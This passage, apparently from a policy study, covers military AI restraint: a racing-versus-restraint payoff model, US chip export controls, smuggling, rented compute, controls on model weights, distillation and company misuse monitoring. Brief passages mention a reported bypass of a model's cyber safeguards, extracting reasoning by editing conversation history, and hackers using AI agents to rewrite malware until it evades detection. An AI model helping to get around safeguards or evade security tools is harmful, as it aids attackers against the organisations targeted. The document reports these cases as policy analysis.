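Now suppose the two states agree to restrain themselves. If one of them races while the other keeps the agreement, the other catches it with probability *p* and imposes a penalty *c*. Racing alone then pays 4 − *pc* on average. Restraint is the better answer to restraint if

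3 > 4 − *pc*, which means *pc* > 1.

To deter cheating, the chance of detection must be above 25 per cent if the penalty is 4, and above 50 per cent if it is 2. A penalty of 1 or less is never enough. If the states face this choice every year, the one that kept the agreement can impose the penalty itself, without a court or treaty body, by starting to race as well. Each year of mutual racing instead of mutual restraint lowers the cheat's payoff by 2, so two such years amount to a penalty of 4.

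Detection makes mutual restraint stable but does not guarantee it. If the penalty applies only to a state that cheats alone, a state whose rival races still does better by racing, which yields 1, than by holding back, which yields 0. Restraint therefore also requires each side to expect the other to hold back. With a penalty of 4 and a 50 per cent chance of detection, racing alone yields 2 on average, and A should restrain itself only if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same.

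The payoff of 4 for racing alone depends on the premise that AI without limits gives an advantage. Suppose unrestrained systems hit the wrong targets or obey instructions planted by an enemy so often that this payoff falls to 2. If one state showed restraint, the other would then do better to do the same, even without inspectors or penalties, because mutual restraint has a payoff of 3. Mutual racing would also remain stable as long as its payoff was still 1. If the failures pushed that payoff below 0 as well, neither state would have a reason to race.

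A government acts on the payoffs it expects. If it overrates unrestrained AI, it will race regardless of the true payoff, which it may discover through its own accidents. A state that knows of a dangerous weakness in such systems may therefore gain by telling its rival, even though its normal instinct would be to keep the weakness secret.

Real governments make separate choices about different military uses of AI. The United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans would decide on the use of nuclear weapons, while both rushed to build drones, perhaps because the payoffs differ. There are also more than two players. Chan warns that terrorists or other countries could combine American and Chinese models to get around the safeguards on each. An agreement between the two governments might not prevent this.

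Denial changes B's payoffs without B's consent. Suppose a chip shortage takes 2 off B's payoff whenever it races. B now gets 2 by racing alone and −1 by racing against A, so it does better to restrain itself whatever A does. A still gets 4 by racing alone, so it has no reason to restrain itself. A therefore gets 4 and B gets 0, which explains why denial appeals to the country that holds the chips. Denial also gives B a strong reason to make its own chips, because it could then race on equal terms and get 1. Chan told Congress that something like this is already happening, with American export controls slowing Chinese AI in the short term but pushing Beijing to build up its chip industry faster.

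## Export controls on AI chips

A government can deny chips to a rival only if the rival can't easily get them elsewhere. The United States is well placed to try, because American companies, above all Nvidia, design the best AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes most of them, relies on American, Dutch and Japanese machines. Since October 2022 the US government has used this position to keep the most capable chips from China, though it has changed the rules several times on which chips and which buyers to allow.

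### How a chip control works

A dealer in Singapore needs an American licence to sell a company in Shanghai a server with eight Nvidia H100s, a chip from 2022 that is now two generations old. The sale needs a licence even though the dealer isn't American and the chips come from Taiwan.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, keeps a list of controlled goods. BIS rates AI chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 can do about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 990 × 16 = 15,800. The list includes data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It also includes some weaker chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area, because a buyer could otherwise wire several together to replace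 a large one.

Exporting a listed chip to certain countries requires a licence. Officials can grant an application, refuse it or attach conditions, and they usually announce in advance how they are likely to decide. An application will almost certainly fail under a "presumption of denial" but may succeed under "case-by-case review". The government can therefore open or close a market without changing the threshold.

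US law applies to a chip dealer in Singapore through the foreign direct product rule, which covers foreign-made goods if the maker used certain American technology or equipment. Almost no factory can make advanced chips without American tools, so the rule covers nearly all of these chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a chip stays covered even after a foreign company builds it into a server. US police cannot enforce the rule in Singapore, but the US government can bar American suppliers from selling to a company that ignores it.

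BIS also requires suppliers to get a licence before selling controlled goods, and often ordinary ones, to anyone on its Entity List. It announced 140 additions to the list in December 2024, according to *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024). The list is easy to evade, because a listed company can buy through a subsidiary that isn't on it. In 2025 the Commerce Department extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed party, but it shelved this change after Beijing threatened to retaliate. David Feith, a former National Security Council official now at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, criticises that decision in *AI and the American Dream* (2026), his testimony to the Senate Banking Committee.

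China could respond to chip export controls by making its own chips, so the United States also restricts exports of the machines used to make them. The most important are extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and the Netherlands has kept them from China since 2019 in coordination with Washington. In December 2024 BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI chip, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*.

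A Chinese designer might also order chips from a factory in Taiwan and lie about what they are for. To address this, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires factories and chip packagers to presume that an advanced chip is a controlled AI chip unless they have good evidence that it isn't.

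### Changes of policy since 2022

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first of these rules on 7 October 2022. Nvidia then sold China modified chips with slower connections between them, which kept the chips just within the limits. On 17 October 2023, BIS changed the test to cover those chips too. BIS described the aim as restricting China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make chips "critical for military advantage". Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) extended the controls to more foreign-made chipmaking equipment. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs summarised the purpose of the 2024 rules as delaying China's development of advanced AI and impairing its chip industry.

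In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with easier terms for close allies, and also covered some model weights. American companies and allied governments protested, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally withdraw it for another 18 months.

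The delay appears to have left a gap in the controls. The Biden administration had made its older restrictions on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries part of the new rule, so when enforcement stopped, it was unclear whether those restrictions still applied. Feith says subsidiaries in Malaysia or Singapore could apparently buy servers full of Blackwells, the generation after the H100, though their parent companies in China could not. On 31 May 2026 BIS stated that such sales need a licence.

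Policy on sales to China itself went back and forth. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and in July it allowed the H20 again. In December Trump agreed to sales of the much stronger H200, which is one generation behind Blackwell. BIS changed its policy the following month from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) sets out the main conditions:

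- Sales to China and Macau could not exceed half of what the company sold to American customers for use at home.
- A third party in the United States had to test the chips.
- Chinese buyers had to follow compliance procedures, including screening.
- Importers paid a 25 per cent tariff when the chips passed through the United States.

The US government approved ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200 chips, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Beijing then restricted imports to encourage companies to use Chinese chips, as Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports, drawing on Reuters. By November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, and several large Chinese internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China of H200s and related chips for the quarter that ended on 25 October.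 On 17 November it announced that it had stopped shipping them but gave no reason.

Congress may soon limit the president's discretion. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that by 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, but neither chamber had passed the final version. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Match Act would give American officials time to persuade allies to restrict sales of chipmaking machines, and then direct the administration to restrict the allies' companies itself. Negotiators softened one part of the Match Act, so ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China but would not be banned from servicing them.

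The Chip Security Act, the third bill, would require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad. In November the Trump administration was commenting on the bills without endorsing them (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). Support grew after the press reported that US intelligence officials suspected a former executive at Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer in Singapore, of working for Chinese intelligence. The officials had also reportedly found that she was close to Nvidia's chief executive. Lawmakers of both parties used the affair to press for stricter controls (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). China's foreign ministry called the espionage allegations unfounded.

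### A training run and a drone

How much a chip control matters depends on how many chips a task needs. Consider a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about the size that outside analysts estimated for the largest runs of 2025. Suppose each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP a second, roughly 40 per cent of an H100's maximum. The run then takes

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 1.25 × 10¹² chip-seconds.

A developer who wants to finish the run in 90 days, or about 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds, needs about 160,000 chips. They would fill 20,000 servers of eight chips each and draw more than 200 megawatts. With 40,000 chips, the same run would take 360 days, by which time a competitor might have moved on to a better model.

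Most military uses need far fewer chips. A finished model runs on a single server, which a smuggler can move in a van. A drone that picks out vehicles in a video feed uses a much smaller model. If the drone's chip does 50 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, its TPP is 400, a twelfth of the main threshold. Training the targeting model may take only a few ordinary graphics cards.

| Task | Chips needed | Likely effect of a control on advanced chips |
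|---|---|---|
| Train a leading general model in 90 days | About 160,000 | Large: the developer must find the chips, house them together and power them |
| Run one copy of a finished model | About eight | Small: one smuggled or rented server is enough |
| Find targets from a drone | One small chip | Almost none: the chip is well below the threshold |

Russia's experience shows that the supply of small chips is hard to stop even with much broader controls. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the United States and its allies restricted sales to Russia of many ordinary processors and memory chips as well as advanced ones. That year the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research body, examined 27 Russian weapons and military systems and reported at least 450 kinds of foreign-made component. Russia had probably bought many of these before the invasion. Old stock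 is less likely to explain the Nvidia module that Ukrainian intelligence reported in the V2U, a drone that appeared three years into the war.

The Kyiv School of Economics estimated that Russia's imports of goods critical to its weapons were only about 10 per cent lower in the first ten months of 2023 than before the sanctions. Traders in third countries had taken over much of the supply. A module the size of a credit card is also easy to hide and has many civilian uses, for example in farm robots and security cameras.

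### China's own chips and the case for controls

Feith bases his case for export controls on scale, which he told the senators matters increasingly in frontier AI because a developer with more chips can train larger models, run more experiments and serve more users. China has excellent engineers, plentiful energy and a government willing to spend, but he argues that it has fewer and worse chips.

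He says that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as the best from Huawei, China's main chip designer, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. A company with weaker chips can make up some of the difference by linking more of them. But the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimates that Huawei will produce the equivalent of only 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, about 1 to 2 per cent of the 6.89 million it estimates for the United States.

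These estimates come from people who favour controls, and the forecast for 2027 assumes that Nvidia and Huawei keep to their published plans. But the gap in quantity is so wide that Huawei would remain far behind even if its output were three times the estimate. Feith also points out that leaders of Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly complained about their limited access to advanced chips.

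It is harder to say how much of the gap the controls caused. China was behind in chipmaking before 2022 and would probably still be behind without them. The best evidence that the controls had an effect comes from extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. Without these machines, a Chinese factory must print fine patterns in several passes with older equipment, which costs more and spoils more chips.

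Critics argue that controls will eventually fail because they push China to replace American technology. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued for years that keeping American companies out of China would help their Chinese competitors. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, made a related point in defending the H200 sales as a way to "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Chinese engineers who write software for Nvidia's chips would have to redo much of it to switch to Huawei's.

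Feith replies that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American controls, and that its drive for self-reliance in chips began long before 2022. He thinks relaxing the controls would give China better chips while it kept developing its own. Beijing's treatment of the H200 partly supports him. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) cites Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at CSET, as saying that China had largely refused delivery even before Nvidia stopped shipping. Beijing evidently wanted its companies to use Chinese chips even when Washington was willing to let them buy better ones.

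But the controls may be one reason for that refusal. A buyer has good reason to find another supplier when its current one has cut it off, resumed sales and changed the terms within two years. Controls could therefore keep China behind for years but eventually make it less dependent on American chips.

The length of the delay depends largely on the chipmaking machines. Feith calls them possibly the most important issue in export control, because a machine can make chips for years, far outlasting the one-time gain in computing power from buying a finished chip. He complains that Dutch and Japanese companies still sell China large amounts of equipment and that American companies do so from offshore sites. ASML expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China. The allies have a commercial reason to resist stricter rules, and they could fairly ask why they should give up these sales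 when the United States has been approving H200 exports.

### Smuggled chips

Many controlled chips reach China illegally. Feith cites a study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, which estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. (One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 chip.) The median estimate of about 660,000 would be roughly a third of China's total computing power.

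A single developer with all 660,000 smuggled chips could carry out four of the 90-day training runs described above at the same time, though the chips are probably spread among many owners. The highest estimate of the number smuggled is more than five times the lowest, but even the lowest would be enough for one such run.

The largest known case of alleged chip smuggling involves Super Micro, an American company that builds servers with Nvidia chips. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged one of its co-founders over an alleged scheme to send $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through Malaysia. US authorities have also spent more than a year investigating whether Megaspeed smuggled chips, according to Hindustan Times' *US lawmakers push tougher AI chip export curbs on China*. Neither case has led to a conviction.

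Researchers have also looked for evidence in the models themselves. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in the weights of leading Chinese open-weight models, suggesting that their developers trained them on Blackwell chips. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on informants or customs records, but it can't show where the chips were or how the developers got access to them. They might have used smuggled chips in China, servers that a subsidiary bought in Malaysia while the rules were unclear, or a rented data centre.

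Feith treats smuggling as a sign that the controls are "biting", because nobody would take such risks for chips they could easily buy. Smuggling is reasonable evidence that chips are scarce, but weaker evidence that the policy works, since every chip that gets through reduces the policy's effect. Feith himself calls the government's response minimal and says additions to the Entity List in 2026 were on course to be the fewest in a decade.

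The Chip Security Act is meant to make diversion easier to detect. One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key so that another machine can't reply in its place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so a chip that replies within 4 milliseconds must be within about 400 kilometres of the server. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip in Shenzhen would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply to a server in Singapore.

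A fast reply therefore rules out distant locations, but a slow one may only mean that the network is busy. The owner can also disconnect the chip, although investigators would then know which chip to look for first. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Around the time of a Senate hearing on 3 December, however, Nvidia announced that it would require many of the cloud companies it supplies abroad to use software that can report the location of its chips. Tracking could help to find missing chips, but it can't recover chips already in China.

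### Rented chips

A Chinese company can also use American chips without owning them by renting time in a foreign data centre. BIS had advised that selling computing capacity fell outside its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. In October 2023 it restricted exports to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. The rule did not explicitly mention renting, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became major importers of AI chips.

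The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026 and formally withdrew the diffusion rule. Suppliers now need a licence to send controlled chips to any data centre worldwide that they know will give Chinese companies access to a combined total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million. The same applies to companies from other countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the threshold equals about 750 H100s.

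The rule still applies after chips are sold. A data centre that later begins to serve Chinese customers above the threshold must get its own licence, and data centres that were already doing so have 90 days to get one. Suppliers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the customer's ultimate parent company is American. The dealer in the earlier example would therefore probably need an American licence just to bring the server into Singapore.

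At 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second each, 750 chips would take more than 50 years to complete the training run described above, so the threshold makes it hard to train a leading model on rented chips. But the same 750 chips would fill more than 90 servers, each able to run a copy of a large trained model. BIS adds up the capacity of data centres that work together as one, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by splitting a training run among them. An operator who only wants to run many copies of a model has less need to link them and could rent chips from several unconnected companies.

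Some Chinese companies expect the rule to hurt them. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said it "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express. Jefferies, an investment bank, forecast that the rule could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the next year, although Nvidia expects other customers to buy the chips. These reactions suggest that rented computing had become an important source of computing power for Chinese companies.

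The rule may not survive in its present form. BIS claims that its 2023 restriction always covered chips whose main user was a Chinese company working remotely, and it advises companies that broke the rule to report themselves, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had earlier supported a bill to restrict remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. A company facing a penalty could cite that support against BIS in court. The version of the AI Overwatch Act in the defence bill has its own provisions on remote access, which might settle the matter.

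Restricting rentals also has a drawback. A foreign government can order a data centre to cut off a customer, but it loses that option if the customer turns to smuggled or Chinese chips instead. The restriction makes sense if the customer's loss of computing power matters more than losing the ability to cut the customer off, which a provider might use in a crisis.

### Civilian and military users

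BIS says the November rule is meant to prevent uses such as cyber-espionage and weapons development, but the rule applies to nearly every Chinese company above the threshold. The main exception is for systems that only recommend products, services or content, such as those used by online shops. A Chinese company that wants to design medicines on the same number of chips needs a licence, which officials may grant.

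The broad restriction has a practical justification. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argues that computing power sold to China for civil use "is the same compute that goes into China for military use" (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *U.S. In 'Indefinite' AI Race With China, Congressmen Say*, 2026). He is right that the same chips can serve both, though he overstates the case if he means that the army uses every civilian data centre. American officials have no reliable way to notice a change of use in China, so a licence that permits only civilian use would depend largely on the buyer's word.

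Purchase records show that the Chinese military has wanted American chips. American companies designed nearly all of the 97 AI chips that CSET researchers identified in the PLA's public purchase records from 2020, before the controls. In January 2024 Reuters reported, citing tender documents, that Chinese military bodies, state research institutes and universities had bought small batches of banned Nvidia chips over the previous year. The Harbin Institute of Technology, which has close ties to the military, bought six A100s to train a model. Feith cites a later Reuters report that two universities close to the PLA were among the buyers of Super Micro's servers.

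These documents show that the buyers could obtain small numbers of controlled chips. Six A100s could not train a leading general model, though they might train software that recognises ships in satellite images. Secret purchases may be much larger, and an army can use a state-owned company's data centre without buying anything.

Beijing can also decide who gets scarce chips. If China has about 2 million H100-equivalents, 20,000 for the armed forces would be only 1 per cent of the total. Beijing could give the armed forces priority and meet a need of that size even if technology companies faced severe shortages, so civilian developers would probably be affected first. The armed forces would still have weaker commercial models to adapt and fewer spare chips for a war.

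Chip controls are therefore a reasonable way to delay China's largest AI projects and make them more expensive, though the delay will shrink if China manages to make advanced chips in large numbers. The case for using them to restrain the PLA's use of drones or targeting software is much weaker. These systems need few advanced chips, and export controls don't change the orders under which Chinese forces use the systems they have.

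## Controls on AI models and on access to them

A government that can't buy enough chips may still be able to use a model that someone else trained. Its agents can steal the weights, or download them if the developer has published them. They can also pay for access to a model on a foreign server, or use that model's answers to train another model to imitate it. Each of these routes is harder to block than the trade in chips.

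In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights. Compressed to half a byte per weight, as is common when running a model, it takes up 1.4 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could send across a border in about 20 minutes. If a thief copied a secret model this way, nothing would be missing from the owner's servers. The thief could then make a thousand more copies for the price of the disks, whereas a smuggler who wanted a thousand more chips would have to buy and move each one.

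When someone abroad uses a hosted model, only questions and answers cross the border, so customs officers have nothing to inspect. But the company that runs the model can read those exchanges, so a government that wants to restrict access depends heavily on that company.

### When export law covers AI software

Most export control lists have no entry for AI models. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, explains that a model may still need a licence if it counts as software or technology for an item on a list. Software counts if it was "specially designed or modified" for developing, producing or using the item. Technology, which includes designs, formulae and other technical data, counts if it is "required" for the item to reach the performance that the list controls.

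Suppose a company uses a standard learning algorithm and 50,000 labelled thermal images of tanks to train a model that guides a missile. The algorithm would probably fail the "required" test because it has so many other uses. The images are harder to classify because their labels suggest what the company is building. The finished model would probably need a licence because the company designed it for a weapon. A general chatbot would normally not need one under either test, even if an army found it more useful than the missile model.

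Catch-all controls can extend to unlisted software, depending on its destination and use. According to SIPRI, they apply to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and to military uses in countries under a UN arms embargo. North Korea is under such an embargo, but China and Russia are not. The United States has its own stricter rules for those two countries.

Information in the public domain is generally exempt from export controls, as is basic scientific research. This protects ordinary science, but the public-domain exemption also means that a developer might need a licence to send controlled weights to a laboratory in Shanghai and not need one to post them online for anyone to download.

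Even where a licence is necessary, officials rarely see the transfer. SIPRI notes that officials need specialised audits and digital forensics to prove a violation, and that some researchers don't realise they are exporters. It suggests adding sensitive AI technologies, such as facial recognition systems, to the lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 states coordinate controls on arms and dual-use goods. But the arrangement decides by consensus, so Russia, as a member, could block an addition aimed at its own army.

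### The American rule on weights and the June 2026 letters

The Biden administration put model weights on the American control list for the first time in January 2025, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the entry covered closed-weight models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. The 90-day training run described earlier would have taken five times as many. The entry did not cover open-weight models of any size.

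The November 2026 rule on rented chips deleted the entry, according to Morrison Foerster. The United States therefore has no general control on model weights, although the 2018 law behind the rule still lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies.

The department used that power for the first time on 12 June 2026, according to an expert cited in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Three days earlier, Anthropic had released Fable 5, a public model with safeguards against cyber misuse. The 12 June order, from commerce secretary Howard Lutnick, required the company to get a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or the related but more specialised Mythos 5. It covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

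The Miami Herald reported that Lutnick's letter gave as its reason the risk that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that another American company had reportedly warned officials about a way to bypass the safeguards. The bypass exposed the models' ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

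Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. On 26 June Lutnick lifted the Mythos 5 requirement for a list of approved organisations, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. He withdrew the requirement for both models on 30 June, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

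It is doubtful that using a model counts as an export. Mayer Brown points out that BIS had not considered remote access to cloud software or rented computing an export if the provider transferred no technology or source code. The military-intelligence rule that Lutnick cited applies only to particular countries, but his order covered the whole world.

A person who sends Fable a question gets an answer but never sees the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is hard to describe as a "release" of technology, the term the regulations use. The government could reply that a customer who collects enough answers can distil the model, so access amounts to a slow release. But a programmer can also reconstruct source code from a finished program with enough effort, and the regulations don't treat giving that program to a foreigner in the United States as an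 export. A company that used Fable sued on 23 June, but Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, so the courts may never settle the question.

The episode showed that the US government can cut off a hosted model within days, but not that it can do so selectively. Hospitals and ministries in allied countries lost access along with any Russian spies using the same tools, and President Macron of France warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation, where America's ability to deny GPS in a crisis led even its allies to build alternatives. There is no public evidence that the order interrupted a hostile operation.

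### Distillation

To distil a model, a developer writes thousands or millions of prompts and sends them to that model, called the teacher. The developer discards the bad answers and trains a weaker model, the student, to reproduce the good ones. The teacher can also grade the student's own attempts, and the developer can use those grades to improve the student. An answer that takes a lot of computing power to generate can be reused many times in training, which appeals to a developer who is short of chips.

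Distillation is common and usually legitimate, and American companies use it to make cheaper models from their own large ones. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, many of which describe the practice openly. For example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a model from Alibaba. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competitors, so the dispute is mainly about breach of contract and fraudulent access.

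In February 2026, three American companies made accusations within two weeks. Google reported a campaign of over 100,000 prompts intended to make its Gemini models reveal their reasoning. It attributed such campaigns to private companies and researchers around the world but named none. In a memo to a House committee, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories, the Taipei Times (2026) reported. According to The News, OpenAI had seen accounts linked to DeepSeek employees reach its models through third-party routers that hid where requests came from.

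Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the most detail. Of its total of over 16 million exchanges, it attributes more than 150,000 to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax, another Chinese developer. The company traced the accounts through internet addresses, shared payment methods and data attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

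These details are specific enough to be credible, but Anthropic published a summary, not the underlying logs. It also competes with the companies it accused and has long supported export controls. DeepSeek and its parent company did not immediately respond to Reuters about OpenAI's memo. In a September 2025 paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek had denied deliberately training on OpenAI's answers but acknowledged that web pages in its training data contained many of them. When American officials raised distillation in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments.

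How much the accused companies gained is harder to establish. If each of the 16 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, they would total about 32 billion, or 0.3 per cent of the 10 trillion in the training example at the start. The developers therefore still had to train a capable model by other means. But good examples of programming or planning, used late in training, can improve a model much more than the same amount of ordinary text. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors, which also included better engineering and data.

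The companies have since tightened their defences, but distillation continues. Anthropic's September report accused seven laboratories in China, including Alibaba and Xiaomi, of the practice, according to ThePrint. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a feature Anthropic introduced in October to stop users from editing a conversation's history, which had helped them extract the model's reasoning. Distillers also buy conversations from third parties to use as training data, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026). This source is harder to cut off, because a company that can block suspicious customers would still struggle to stop genuine ones from selling saved answers.

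The US government has threatened more action against distillation than it has taken. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote in July that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table", and China warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models. Zhou reports that by mid-October the US government had put no company on the list over distillation. A bill that month would only direct a federal agency to develop voluntary standards for detecting distillation (The Korea Times' *US bill names N. Korea, Iran among countries of concern* (2026)).

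### Companies as gatekeepers

A company that hosts a model can refuse customers based on their location or ownership. Anthropic does not sell commercial access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. But resellers can hide a customer's location and ownership. Anthropic found one reseller running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replacing accounts as Anthropic closed them. The reseller also mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

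Identity checks also fail when an intruder uses somebody else's account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a criminal case in which hackers stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The company was a real customer, so checking its identity more carefully would not have helped.

Monitoring can catch such cases because it is based on behaviour, but state operators are rare among millions of users. Suppose a company has 10 million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to state operators. A program that catches 90 per cent of the operators and wrongly flags one ordinary account in 1,000 would flag 900 operators and about 10,000 innocent customers. Investigators would have to review them all, and closing every flagged account would mostly punish innocent people.

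The same report, published on 10 September, covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one, a case of distillation, involved Fable or Mythos-class models.

One case shows the value and the limits of this kind of control. A group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and its methods and targets fit Russian state espionage. The group used AI agents to test its malware against security products and rewrite it until it went undetected. It stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system and the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts. Anthropic disrupted the group's use of Claude and shared intelligence where appropriate, but it could not retrieve what the group had stolen.

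Google has published similar reports on Gemini. In January 2025 it described government-backed hackers from more than 20 countries using the model. They used it mostly for research, translation and help with code, and Google saw no sign that they were developing new capabilities. In February 2026 it reported that a North Korean group had used Gemini to profile people at defence companies. Anthropic's more recent cases involve much more automation, but the two companies studied different users and models, so the reports don't measure how fast hackers are improving.

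Each company sees only its own users. If Anthropic bans a group and the group moves to Gemini or a private copy of another model, Anthropic may mistake its disappearance for a success. Companies also choose what to publish, and reporting that they disrupted spies makes them look vigilant. Anthropic says its cases are notable examples, not typical misuse, so nobody can use them to estimate how often state operators succeed unnoticed. Outside evidence supports some details. In July 2026, for instance, Microsoft independently described the method GTG-20006 used to attack hotel guests' devices.

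### Open-weight models in military hands

None of these company controls works on a model that an army runs on its own computers. The best-known case is ChatBIT, a military chatbot described in a June 2024 paper by Chinese researchers, including members of the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's main research body. Reuters reported in November 2024 that the researchers had started with an early 13-billion-parameter version of Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, and trained it further on about 100,000 military dialogues. They wanted ChatBIT to help with intelligence work and operational decisions.

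Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company had no way to enforce the ban against the PLA. Meta called the use unauthorised and pointed out that the model was old. There is no public evidence that a military unit used ChatBIT.

The adaptation would have needed very little computing power, because Meta had already done the pretraining, which takes far more. If each dialogue contained 500 tokens, training on all of them once would take about 6 × 1.3 × 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁷ = 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. A single advanced chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second could finish in under three hours.

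The PLA now needs American models less. Reuters reported in October 2025 that about a dozen tenders from PLA bodies that year mentioned DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights. Even a complete American ban on publishing weights would leave these models available. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team found malware that used a model from Alibaba, another Chinese company, to generate commands to run on infected computers. The team linked the malware, with moderate confidence, to a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence. The malware reached the model through Hugging Face, which could have blocked its access, but the hackers could also have put a copy of the model on their own server.

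Woodward and Rogoyski compare open weights with encryption software, which the United States tried to keep from foreign rivals in the 1990s. The controls failed as the knowledge spread through academic papers and free software, and the government had largely dismantled them by 2000. The comparison fits open weights well but closed models less well, because a competent programmer could write encryption software from a textbook, whereas training a leading model takes a great many chips.

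### How far open models trail closed ones

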